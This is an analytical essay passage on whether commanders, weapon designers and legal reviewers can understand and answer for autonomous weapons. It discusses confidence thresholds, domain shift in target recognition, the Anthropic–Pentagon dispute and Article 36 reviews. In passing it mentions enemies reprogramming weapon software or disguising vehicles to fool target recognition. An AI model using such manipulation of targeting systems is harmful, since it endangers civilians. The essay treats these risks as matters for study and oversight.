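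Generals already compare weapons, ask about civilians and check whether crews know their jobs. They find it much harder to judge whether a weapon can be used lawfully in a particular place, because that depends on how well its software works around the local vehicles and buildings and in the local weather. To judge whether the enemy could take control of the weapon, a general would need to know about flaws that the enemy's engineers may have found before her own did.

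Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Saxon's list to argue that we cannot assume commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it. They add that the military value of speed may influence how much human judgement an army considers necessary. A commander may therefore have to make a difficult assessment and also resist pressure to launch.

They argue from the difficulty of the task and report no study of how well commanders perform it. A general also has a staff to do much of the work, and she can rely on the conditions of use that legal reviewers attach to their approval. An army that used the same weapon in the same kind of country for years would probably produce officers who knew well how it behaves. The worry is most serious for a new weapon in an unfamiliar place, where training has to make up for missing experience. That training has to teach her in which conditions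 the weapon's test results no longer predict its behavior, as well as how to operate its controls.

### Do computers weaken a commander's sense of responsibility?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also doubt that commanders meet the ownership part of the condition. A commander may have a strict legal duty to take responsibility for a weapon and still not see its actions as hers, especially if she has little training or experience with it. They cite works by Cummings, Mark Coeckelbergh and Saxon for the claim that dependence on computers weakens people's sense of responsibility, but report no measurements.

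Much of the research on trust in automation concerns a different failing, over-trust. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe it as overconfidence in what a machine can do, which may lead operators to miss its errors. They cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which indicated that people's trust in a robot depends mainly on its performance and other attributes, and less on the people themselves or the surroundings. If this holds for commanders, an officer whose weapon has done well on ten missions in the desert may trust it too much on the eleventh, in a town. That would be a reason to doubt that she understands the weapon, but it would not show that she feels less responsible, since she could still be ready to answer for everything it does.

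A 2024 finding by Lushenko and Sparrow, also cited by Hepworth and colleagues, is a little more relevant. American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed machines than in teams where machines directed humans. The cadets evidently cared about who was in charge, but we cannot infer from this how responsible they would feel after a wrongful strike. They also have not yet held command.

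The claim is also more plausible for operators than for commanders. An operator with only seconds to veto a strike can easily come to see the decision as the machine's. A commander usually has longer to think, and she gives the order to deploy the weapon. Himmelreich quotes a US Army regulation under which commanders are "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Even leaving aside the criminal law on superiors, an officer who has absorbed that rule can at least understand that others may hold her to account.

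On the strict reading, the commander must actually see the weapon's behaviour as hers to answer for, and a regulation cannot prove that she does. She may never have seen the target or known that it existed. Still, officers constantly learn in military life to answer for what others do on their orders, while they have no comparable way of learning how a target-recognition system fails. Commanders therefore seem more likely to meet the ownership part of the condition than the knowledge part.

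### Verifying a target that nobody has found yet

The law of war already requires people to know something about what they attack. Sari divides the Article 57 duty to verify targets into four tasks. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to gather information about the possible target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that what they are about to attack is the target they assessed.

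The duty applies to a particular person or object. Even if rocket launchers are always military objectives, somebody must establish whether the shape on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. In the Dragomir Milošević case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber similarly refused to judge whether attacks were lawful by the character of the zones in which they took place. The duty also continues until the attack. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has moved elsewhere.

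A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has no particular object to verify. The ICRC deals with this by treating each strike as an attack that begins when somebody activates the weapon. At that moment the commander must assess every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period, and allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

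To make such an assessment, she must understand how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, how the weapon might err or malfunction, and how it will react to tampering, decoys and other countermeasures. The ICRC compares this to knowing whether a guided bomb follows a satellite signal, which can be faked, or a laser, which smoke can disrupt. The ICRC would consider an attack indiscriminate if she activated the weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. On this view, an officer may not launch a weapon if all she knows is that it is unpredictable.

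Sari thinks the ICRC has misunderstood the duty. Nobody can finish verifying a target that has not yet been found, so the duty continues after launch and the weapon carries out part of it. Sari argues that if humans had to make every legal assessment before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and neither the ICRC nor most states believe that. The law places the duty on people but does not require a person to perform each step. But if people could feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible would, other things being equal, require them to take part.

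This does not relieve commanders of their other duties. They cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage until there is a specific target, and by then the weapon is already on its way. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon could send information back to humans, which would slow it down. It could make the assessment itself, which is beyond current AI systems. Or its designers could program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which would make it much less useful. A commander who relies on the last option must know how well the weapon detects such risks, because it will not break off the attack if it fails to detect one.

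For the tracing condition, the ICRC's position and Sari's are closer than they look, because both require the commander to know what will set the weapon off. The ICRC's position requires her to foresee what kinds of strike the weapon might carry out. Sari's lets her leave some of the verification to a machine, but she then has to know how well the machine verifies.

Commanders can understand what some weapons may do much more easily than others. The Harpy drone responds to a hostile radar's signal, which is also what makes the radar a target. A trained commander can ask her staff what else in the area sends out a similar signal. She cannot know who will be beside the radar, so she also needs to choose an area where she has good reason to think there are no civilians. If she does both, and knows how the drone has performed in such conditions, she can reasonably claim to understand what it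 may do.

Sari contrasts the Harpy with a hypothetical weapon based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. The hypothetical weapon searches an area for several types of military vehicle, compares its camera images with features it has learned, ranks the matches and chooses among them. Those features are only proxies for the legally relevant facts, and the commander may not know which features the weapon uses. Even if she specifies which vehicles it should attack, she cannot know which farm lorries it will mistake for them unless someone has already found out. In a busy district, even a conscientious commander would probably not meet the knowledge part of the condition.

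The type of target also matters. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect a certain type of enemy submarine. But civilians fleeing in utility trucks may trigger a weapon designed to detect trucks of the same shape that soldiers have taken over. A commander could know about this danger and be unable to remove it without choosing another weapon.

### Instructions written in advance

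In 2023, Devitt, who described the tank soldier with the false data feed, proposed "advance control directives" as a remedy. Hepworth and colleagues summarise these as well-bounded actions that an autonomous system may carry out across a range of scenarios. Devitt took the idea from medicine, where patients can record in advance which treatments they would accept if they became unable to speak for themselves. A commander who had already decided what the weapon may do would not have to supervise it constantly.

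Writing such directives would probably improve the commander's understanding and her sense of ownership. To say what the weapon should do if a radar stands next to a clinic, she has to ask whether there are clinics in the area and whether the weapon can recognise one. The directives would also record what she permitted, which would make it harder for her to see a permitted strike as the machine's decision.

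But directives cover only the scenarios someone has thought of. When a patient's illness develops in a way the form does not mention, doctors and relatives can discuss what the patient would have wanted. A weapon out of contact can do only what its software makes it do. The commander could add a general rule that the weapon must break off in any unfamiliar situation, but the weapon would then have to detect that the situation is unfamiliar.

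A weapon can act against its commander's wishes even in a situation her directive covers. Himmelreich's commander had already told the drone to attack only legitimate targets, and she could have added an explicit order to spare anyone who surrenders. The drone would still have bombed the column if it had failed to recognise the surrender. So a directive states what the commander wants, but her ability to foresee what the weapon will do depends on how reliably it recognises the situations the directive describes.

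### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human command" for a broader proposal to extend mission command to machines. NATO and many Western militaries have adopted this philosophy, which has roots in the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, and leaves her subordinates to decide how to achieve that result. Under the proposal, machines would also act on their own within the bounds of her intent.

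They argue that direct control gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that it depends on communication links that an enemy can disrupt. These are objections to requiring constant supervision, which is roughly how they define meaningful human control, but not to the view of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who never required anyone to supervise the weapon during an attack. Human command therefore has to meet the same condition as any other arrangement, which is that the person in command understands what the machine may do.

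Mission command works with people partly because they can fill the gaps in their orders. A commander may not foresee how her lieutenant will take a bridge, but she knows how the army trained him. If he finds the bridge full of refugees, she can expect him to realise that she would not want him to shell it. He can also answer for his own choice. In their table of the principles of mission command, Hepworth and colleagues mark mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative as only partly applicable. They also accept that in complex environments a machine is more likely to misinterpret its orders and exceed its bounds.

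They also argue that autonomous weapons create no responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to deployment. Such a chain would help investigators find out who approved the weapon and who launched it. But each person in it might have relied on somebody else to understand the weapon, and then nobody would meet the knowledge part of the condition.

How well the commander can foresee what the machine will attack then depends on how tightly her orders constrain it. She might order it to destroy radars of three known types, in one valley, before noon. This gives her about as much foresight as she would have with the Harpy, and calling the arrangement command adds little. If she orders it to keep the enemy out of the valley and leaves the method to the machine, she gets the flexibility that Hepworth and colleagues want, but she no longer knows what it will attack.

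## Can the engineers who design the weapon meet the condition?

A commander can order a weapon to attack only three types of radar, but her order has no effect unless designers have already made the weapon able to distinguish those types from others. Some of these designers are software engineers in private companies, and others are officials who write the requirements or run the government's own tests.

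### Choices that a commander cannot undo

Designers decide which kinds of object the weapon can tell apart. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested how well publicly available models could find people and vehicles in military scenes. It put cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single class called "vehicle", which made it easier to evaluate models trained on civilian images. That was reasonable for an experiment, but a weapon with the same classes could not be set to spare buses, because its software would not distinguish a bus from a tank.

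Designers also choose the examples the software learns from. Heslinga (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, notes that real images of camouflaged military vehicles are particularly hard to collect and label. Heslinga therefore uses generative AI to add camouflage to pictures of 15 classes of vehicle, while preserving each vehicle's shape. If a weapon learns from such pictures, its designers have guessed how the enemy will hide its vehicles. A commander who discovers that they guessed wrong cannot retrain the weapon on the spot.

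Designers also set the weapon's fallback behaviour, which is what it does when it loses contact with its users or finds no clear match. It might fly home, keep circling, destroy itself or attack the best match available. Designers choose what the operator sees, too. If her screen shows only "rocket launcher", she cannot know that the software rated "lorry" almost as likely.

Organisations settle many of these matters before anyone writes code. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) lists the system's objectives, the acceptable level of risk and the division of tasks between people and machines among these early decisions. Designers can leave some choices open, for example by letting the commander adjust the confidence threshold the weapon must meet before it attacks. But they still choose the range of settings and the default, and the commander has to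 understand what each setting would mean in practice.

### How a threshold trades one error for another

Target-recognition software usually gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches a target class. Designers set a confidence threshold, and the weapon attacks only objects that score above it. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful strikes but lets more real targets escape. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, recommends a balance between finding targets and avoiding false alarms.

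Suppose a weapon searches a district that contains 100 military lorries and 1,000 civilian ones. It has plenty of ammunition and comes across every lorry. These invented figures show what might happen at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Military lorries attacked | Military lorries missed | Civilian lorries attacked | Wrongful share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 84 | 16 | 8 | 9% |
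| 0.5 | 93 | 7 | 14 | 13% |

If the threshold is lowered from 0.9 to 0.7, the weapon destroys 24 more military lorries and 6 more civilian ones. Lowering it again to 0.5 adds only 9 military lorries but another 6 civilian ones. Better software could improve every row of the table, but somebody would still have to choose a threshold. Tests cannot determine which threshold is right, because that depends on how bad it is to kill a civilian driver compared with letting a military lorry escape.

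Decision theory shows how a threshold for attacking weighs wrongful strikes against missed targets. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a lawful target, *W* the badness of a wrongful strike and *M* the badness of missing a real target. The expected harm of attacking is (1 − *p*)*W*, and the expected harm of holding fire is *pM*. Attacking is better only if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*). If the weapon's scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 treats a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a missed target, and a threshold of 0.5 treats the two as equally bad. A programmer who sets the threshold at 0.5 may never have considered this ratio, but the weapon will attack as if she had chosen it.

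A low threshold of certainty can sometimes be more humane than a high one. If a gun that defends a ship misses an incoming missile, hundreds of people may die, so a low threshold may be right on the open sea. The legal duty to verify targets does not specify what percentage of certainty is enough, so it does not determine how high the threshold should be.

A team can also adopt a threshold without weighing any of this. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested software that finds drones in heat images at a threshold of 0.25, the default in the widely used software package for that family of detectors. At that setting, the detectors missed more than half of the drones, even in the kind of images they were trained on. Using a default is harmless in a benchmark, but in a weapon it would determine how many targets escape and how many wrongful strikes occur.

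### How well do test results carry over?

Designers know better than anyone else how a weapon performed in tests and how it typically fails, and they know which conditions they never tested. Recent research shows how much performance can change when conditions change.

Deep neural networks now identify vehicles in radar images with about 99% accuracy under standard test conditions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that, on a newer collection of images, a network still named the right vehicle 63.3% of the time when the vehicle had been erased from each picture. It had learned to recognise the ground on which each type of vehicle stood, much as the wolf classifier had learned to recognise snow. In another test from the same collection, the network learns from simple scenes and then has to identify vehicles in cluttered ones. Accuracy there is very low, and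 removing the background raised it by 8 percentage points.

The heat-image study found a similar problem when the software was tested on one collection of images. If the software had learned from that same collection, about 3% of the objects it flagged as drones were something else, but if it had learned from a different collection, 76% were. A weapon that fired at everything the software flagged in the second case would make a mistake in about three of every four shots.

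*SULAND v2* (2026) tested software that finds landmines in ordinary colour images from drones and ground robots. Every detector lost accuracy outside its training conditions, some far more than others. The paper recommends that developers report results from unfamiliar conditions separately, because high accuracy under familiar conditions is not evidence that a system will be robust in use.

These studies tested detectors on collections of images, not in finished weapons. A weapon may combine several sensors, and an arms company may have far more data than a university. But the same weakness appears with radar, heat and colour images, so designers have good reason to expect it in a new weapon until their own tests show otherwise.

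Such studies can also give designers the kind of foresight that the tracing condition needs. The radar researchers trained networks on 14 different sets of viewing angles and tested each network on every angle left out of its training. Accuracy depended on how far the new angle was from the nearest training angle, not on how many angles the network had seen. A designer who knows this can tell a commander which angles of approach to avoid. In the landmine study, the type of detector mattered more than its size, so designers can reduce the problem by choosing a sturdier type.

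They can also adapt a detector to a particular place. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in road networks, city layouts, vehicle types and lighting among the causes of poor performance in new regions. Its method uses generative AI to narrow the gap between the old environment and the new one, and it improved a standard accuracy score by 4 to 23% over training on the old environment alone. To use this method, designers must know where the weapon will be used.

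### What designers cannot foresee

Engineers usually don't know what effects the weapon will have, because those depend on how many civilians are on the road. In the example of the lorries, 9% of strikes were wrongful at a threshold of 0.7. If the army sent the same weapon to a district with only 10 military lorries and 1,000 civilian ones, the weapon would attack about eight of each. Roughly half of its strikes would then be wrongful, even though it recognised each type of lorry exactly as well as before. The designer who chose 0.7 might know everything about the software and still be badly wrong about its effects.

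Nor can the designer know what disguises an enemy will devise after capturing one of the weapons and studying it.

With software that learns from examples, designers may also be unable to explain a particular mistake. They can inspect the millions of numbers that the software uses to turn an image into a score, but no single number stands for "has a gun barrel". They can also test what the software relies on by erasing parts of an image, such as the vehicle, but only for the features they think to erase. After a strike on a bus, designers might reproduce the error many times without finding which feature of the bus caused it.

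GIGA (2026), a German research institute, distinguishes between offline and online learning. After offline learning, the software stays as it was when the designers tested it. Online learning continues during operations, so the weapon's behaviour may change. GIGA concludes that programmers cannot predict how learning algorithms will evolve in use, which is a strong objection to weapons that learn online. With offline learning, designers fail to foresee errors because the surroundings have changed, not the software.

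How much designers understand therefore depends on how varied those surroundings are. Engineers who design a gun to defend ships from missiles know that it will operate at sea against fast objects approaching the ship, so they can test most of what matters and plausibly claim to know the main kinds of error, their causes and their approximate rates. If they design a drone to hunt lorries for any army that buys it, they can list the kinds of error but cannot say how often each will occur in an unfamiliar town.

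### Do designers see the weapon's behaviour as theirs?

GIGA gives reasons to doubt that civilian engineers meet the ownership part of the condition. They work outside the military chain of command, have no training in the law of war and may never learn how their work is used in combat. The software that helps a drone find a person can be the same whether the drone delivers medicine or explosives, so an engineer may not think of herself as a weapons designer.

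Some engineers clearly feel answerable for military uses of their work. In February 2026, more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist to limit how the US military could use its Gemini models (Fortune, 2026). But this is weak evidence about engineers who build weapons, since those who feel most answerable may refuse to do that work or leave.

Ariel Conn and Ingvild Bode (2025) want institutions to create this sense of ownership instead of hoping that engineers already have it. They argue that accountability should begin with research, design, testing and procurement, before a weapon reaches its users. Heijnen (2024) likewise holds that people must establish meaningful human control during governance, design and development as well as during operations. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) similarly define responsible AI in terms of traceable human decisions and actions throughout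 a system's life.

Conn and Bode recommend two tools. One is a framework from IEEE-SA, the standards body of an international association of engineers. It covers a military AI system from the first idea to retirement and identifies the decisions that people have to make at each stage. If an organisation used it properly, somebody would have to choose a confidence threshold deliberately and put their name to it, which would make it much harder for a default setting to go unexamined.

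The other tool is a nine-level scale of Human Readiness Levels. Engineers have long used a similar scale to judge whether a technology works well enough to leave the laboratory. The human version measures whether the technology suits its users and whether they are prepared to use it. The lowest levels cover early research on what users need and can do, the middle levels cover trials with prototypes, and the highest require full testing and successful use in real operations. A weapon that hits every target on the test range could still score poorly if its operators misread the screen.

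Both tools would also help with the knowledge part of the condition. Designers who watch soldiers use a prototype learn about errors that testing the software alone would not reveal. But an engineer can sign a form without feeling responsible for what follows, and a readiness level is of little use in predicting how the weapon will perform in a place where nobody has tried it. The tools would probably do most good if the people who signed also had the power to delay delivery and later received reports on how the weapon had performed.

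### Three objections to relying on designers

Designers have no authority over how an army uses the weapon, so an engineer cannot choose the area, shorten the mission or call it off. The tracing condition does not explicitly require authority, so this alone does not disqualify her. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody who can prevent a bad outcome, and she can do that only through her work on the weapon. She can fix a fault, warn the users about it, program the weapon to shut down outside the conditions she has tested, or refuse to deliver it. These powers are considerable if she finds the fault in time, but she may not even hear about a fault that first appears in combat.

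The work is also divided among many firms. One company makes the camera, a subcontractor labels the images, another trains the recognition software and a main contractor puts everything together. The person who chose the images may know about their gaps without knowing that the software will guide a missile, and the main contractor may not know about the gaps. Since one person must meet both parts of the condition, a project with many experts may still have nobody who qualifies. A chief engineer or head of testing could qualify, but only if the subcontractors have to share their data and failure reports with her.

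Finally, a commander makes her own decision between the designers' work and the strike. We do not usually blame a knife maker for a stabbing. If the designers have warned her that the weapon mistakes lorries for rocket launchers in snow, and she sends it into the snow anyway, most of the responsibility is hers. If they hid this weakness or never looked for it, she has not chosen to take that risk, and her position is closer to that of the driver whose tea somebody drugged. So designers can pass much of the responsibility to the commander, but only by telling her what they know. Whether a court could convict a programmer who kept quiet is a separate question.

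### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 two American courts considered a developer's attempt to limit how its product was used. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Contractors can build Claude into military systems, though it is not itself a weapon. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts, Anthropic's terms for military work had always ruled out two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on these two. Metz (2026), in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reports that the company wanted assurances on both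 and that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He told the Pentagon that the company based its limits on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not questioning how the military ran its operations. In effect, he was claiming the sort of knowledge that the tracing condition requires. The company also had ethical motives, since it said that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values.

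The Pentagon's main complaint was about authority. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. He also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept the new terms. When it refused, he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, which excluded it from defence contracts.

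Supporters of the government thought that no supplier should have such influence. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is reasonable if an officer might have to call the company during an attack.

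On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside one of the designations. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, but added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Her findings also show how little a developer may control after delivery. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model running on military systems, or see what users asked it. Only the contract banned autonomous warfare, and the company had no technical means of enforcing the ban. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operational decisions.

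A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It applied a broader law, passed in 2018, and said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority did not doubt that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives were irrelevant. It reasoned that even without a remote off switch, the company shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the military could not keep using old versions indefinitely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also worried that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deliberate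 and deceptive subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforced limits on the use of its product.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the rehearing. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon, without waiting for the courts, was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

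The appeals court based its reasoning on the fact that training shapes how a model behaves, which supports the view that designers influence what happens in the field. But the ruling also gives other companies a reason not to act on any sense of ownership. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. Such a company may find it safer to permit all lawful uses and treat the results as its customer's responsibility.

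The government can reply that soldiers are bound by the law of war and serve under elected leaders, while a company answers mainly to its owners. That is a good reason to let the military decide how to use a model, but it doesn't give the military the knowledge of failure modes that Amodei said his company had. Someone on the government's side has to acquire that knowledge, most likely the Pentagon's own testers, who evaluate each new model before approving it. They are designers too, and they can learn more about the intended missions than Anthropic could.

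## Can the lawyers who review new weapons meet the condition?

Testers can find out that a weapon mistakes some civilian lorries for military ones, but legal reviewers decide whether an army may lawfully use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers could hardly determine this without knowing what the weapon does, so a conscientious reviewer seems a good candidate to meet the knowledge part of the tracing condition.

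### How a review works

A state's duty to review a new weapon begins while it is still only studying the idea. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the review can be brief at that stage but must be more thorough once development begins. The last review, before the weapon enters service, may be short again if an earlier one has cleared the weapon. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's approval. It may also want to use the weapon differently.

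The review covers more than the warhead. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that reviewers must consider a targeting sensor along with the missile if the sensor is a critical component of the missile system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome as a single weapon system because it goes from spotting an incoming rocket to firing at it without interruption. By the same reasoning, the reviewer of an autonomous weapon has to examine its target-recognition software as well as its warhead.

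The treaty does not specify who should carry out the review. Buchan accepts a permanent committee, a temporary one or a single official in a defence ministry. But according to a post on the ICRC's blog, Article 36 requires a formal procedure and a standing mechanism. In the US Army, the National Security Law Division reviews weapons on behalf of the Judge Advocate General, the army's senior lawyer. Even a commander in the field may conduct a review with help from her legal adviser, but Buchan doubts they would have the expertise to assess a complex AI system.

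Reviewers work largely from evidence produced by others, which may include test results, computer models, laboratory studies, technical specifications, an account of how the designers trained the software, and assessments of the weapon's effects on health and the environment. Buchan expects reviewers to understand this material well enough to judge it, though not to be engineers, so they have to work closely with technical experts. Two researchers he quotes went further in 2017 and asked for a good grasp of computer science, robotics, biotechnology and neuroscience, which few lawyers have.

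Article 36 prescribes no method. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland, a senior lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, describes the steps that states traditionally follow:

1. They ask whether they are dealing with a new weapon, means or method of warfare. If not, they need no review.
2. They ask whether any rule that binds the state specifically prohibits or restricts it, as a 1997 treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines.
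3. If no such rule applies, they turn to the general rules against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects.
4. They may then apply national policy, which can be stricter than the law.

Buchan wants reviewers to check the weapon against all the international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. Lawyers disagree about whether that law includes the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. If the clause is a rule in its own right, a reviewer might rely on it alone to reject a weapon that targets people. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this reading, and he uses the clause only to help interpret other rules.

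The reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions of use. Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, lets a reviewer find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to a list of "employment considerations". Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. Because burning people can cause unnecessary suffering, the reviewer should permit its use only against structures and vehicles with nobody in them. This condition helps only if the weapon, or the person who sends it, can tell whether a vehicle is empty.

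### What the review leaves to the commander

Reviewers judge a weapon in its normal or expected use. They do not have to consider every way a soldier might misuse it, since any weapon would fail that test. They do not judge particular attacks either. US government lawyers first ask whether the law of war prohibits a new weapon in itself, then separately review each operation that uses it, according to a statement quoted in CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a page from a NATO-affiliated research centre.

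They have to be separate because distinction and proportionality depend on facts that no reviewer has. Buchan uses an example from the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, in which a soldier hears rustling in a dense wood and fires blindly into it. She is probably making an indiscriminate attack. But the same shots are probably lawful if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from that wood. Examining her rifle would not show which case applied. Proportionality is even harder to assess in advance, because it depends on the target's military value at the time and how many civilians are near it.

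The general rules in the third step therefore exclude very little. The American statement describes an inherently indiscriminate weapon as one that nobody could use consistently with distinction and proportionality. Suppose a weapon mistakes every civilian car for a tank. An army could still use it lawfully in a desert with no cars, so it would not be inherently indiscriminate in this sense.

This division of labour works well for rifles, because the soldier who pulls the trigger also distinguishes military targets from civilians. An autonomous weapon does part of that work itself after the commander has launched it. If the reviewer leaves all of targeting law to the commander, and the commander assumes the reviewer has checked whether the weapon can tell a bus from a troop carrier, then perhaps nobody has checked. In his doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by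 AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland concludes that the traditional review is not enough to determine whether an autonomous weapon is lawful.

Copeland proposes an additional step he calls a functional review. For each targeting task that the software performs, reviewers identify the legal rule that governs it and the standard the software has to reach. They obtain data on the software's performance and have the software tested in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. Then they assess the legal risk in each setting and decide how much human control the task needs. A weapon may perform a task lawfully in one situation and unlawfully in another. Australia wrote this step into its revised guide, and in March 2024 Copeland expected a trial of one to two years.

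A reviewer who did all this properly would know roughly as much about the weapon's errors as the knowledge part of the condition can sensibly require, though he might misjudge their consequences, as a designer might. But if he asked only the traditional questions, he could approve the same weapon without learning about its errors.

### How many states review their weapons?

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews, and in 2016 the campaign group Article 36 put the number with a known review process at fewer than 30. Some states may review weapons without telling anyone, but most of those required to review new weapons probably do not.

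The United States has not joined the treaty. It has reviewed its weapons since before the treaty existed, but as a matter of policy. It has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", meaning the unwritten law that can bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel also conducts reviews and praises them, but it does not call them a customary duty either. The ICRC disagrees with both. It thinks a duty to review weapons follows from every state's obligation under the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for the law of war. Buchan partly agrees. He thinks the Conventions require a review before a state fields a weapon, but not while it is studying or developing one. US reviews therefore depend largely on a policy that a later government could change.

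Most reviews take place in secret for reasons of national security. Buchan observes that this secrecy leads to uneven rigour and to doubts about whether some states conduct reviews seriously or at all. The ICRC asks states to share their procedures, though not necessarily their conclusions, and some have begun to do so. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a meeting in Geneva in March 2025, the third of its kind, at which government experts described how their countries review autonomous weapons.

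Secrecy also makes it difficult to know whether reviews ever stop a weapon. Article 36 reported in 2016 a lack of evidence that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. This does not prove much, since a state that rejects a weapon has no duty to announce it. But governments also cannot easily show that their reviewers are strict.

### What AI makes hard for a reviewer to foresee

Buchan identifies several features of AI that can prevent even a reviewer who works closely with engineers from establishing whether a weapon complies with the law. Modern systems are often opaque, so even their developers cannot always explain their behaviour. A weapon may distinguish combatants from civilians very reliably in tests, but Buchan warns that without a technical explanation its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". The software may have learned a shortcut, like the classifier that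 recognised wolves by the snow in the photographs, and engineers can test only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

A reviewer can deal more easily with software trained on incomplete, synthetic or biased data. He can ask which terrain, seasons and types of vehicle training and tests covered, and limit his approval to those. At a meeting described in Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency called perfect predictability impossible but still expected a state to understand what its weapon could do and to train the people who control it.

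If a weapon keeps learning during operations, then by the time it kills somebody, its software may differ from the version the reviewer approved. The reviewer can require the designers to switch off this learning before delivery, and would then have to consider only the changes that people make deliberately.

Finally, an enemy might break into the software during development or in the field and reprogram the weapon to attack civilians, or alter a school bus so that the weapon mistakes it for a military transport. Restricting the conditions of use helps less here, because an army can choose not to use its weapon in snow but can't stop an enemy from disguising buses. The reviewer can ask only how the weapon performed against the tricks that testers tried.

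### When the engineers cannot explain the weapon

Buchan argues that technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewer can restrict the weapon to defensive use, confine it to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control for as long as it is deployed. If these measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer can conclude that nobody could use the weapon lawfully, and the state must then not deploy it.

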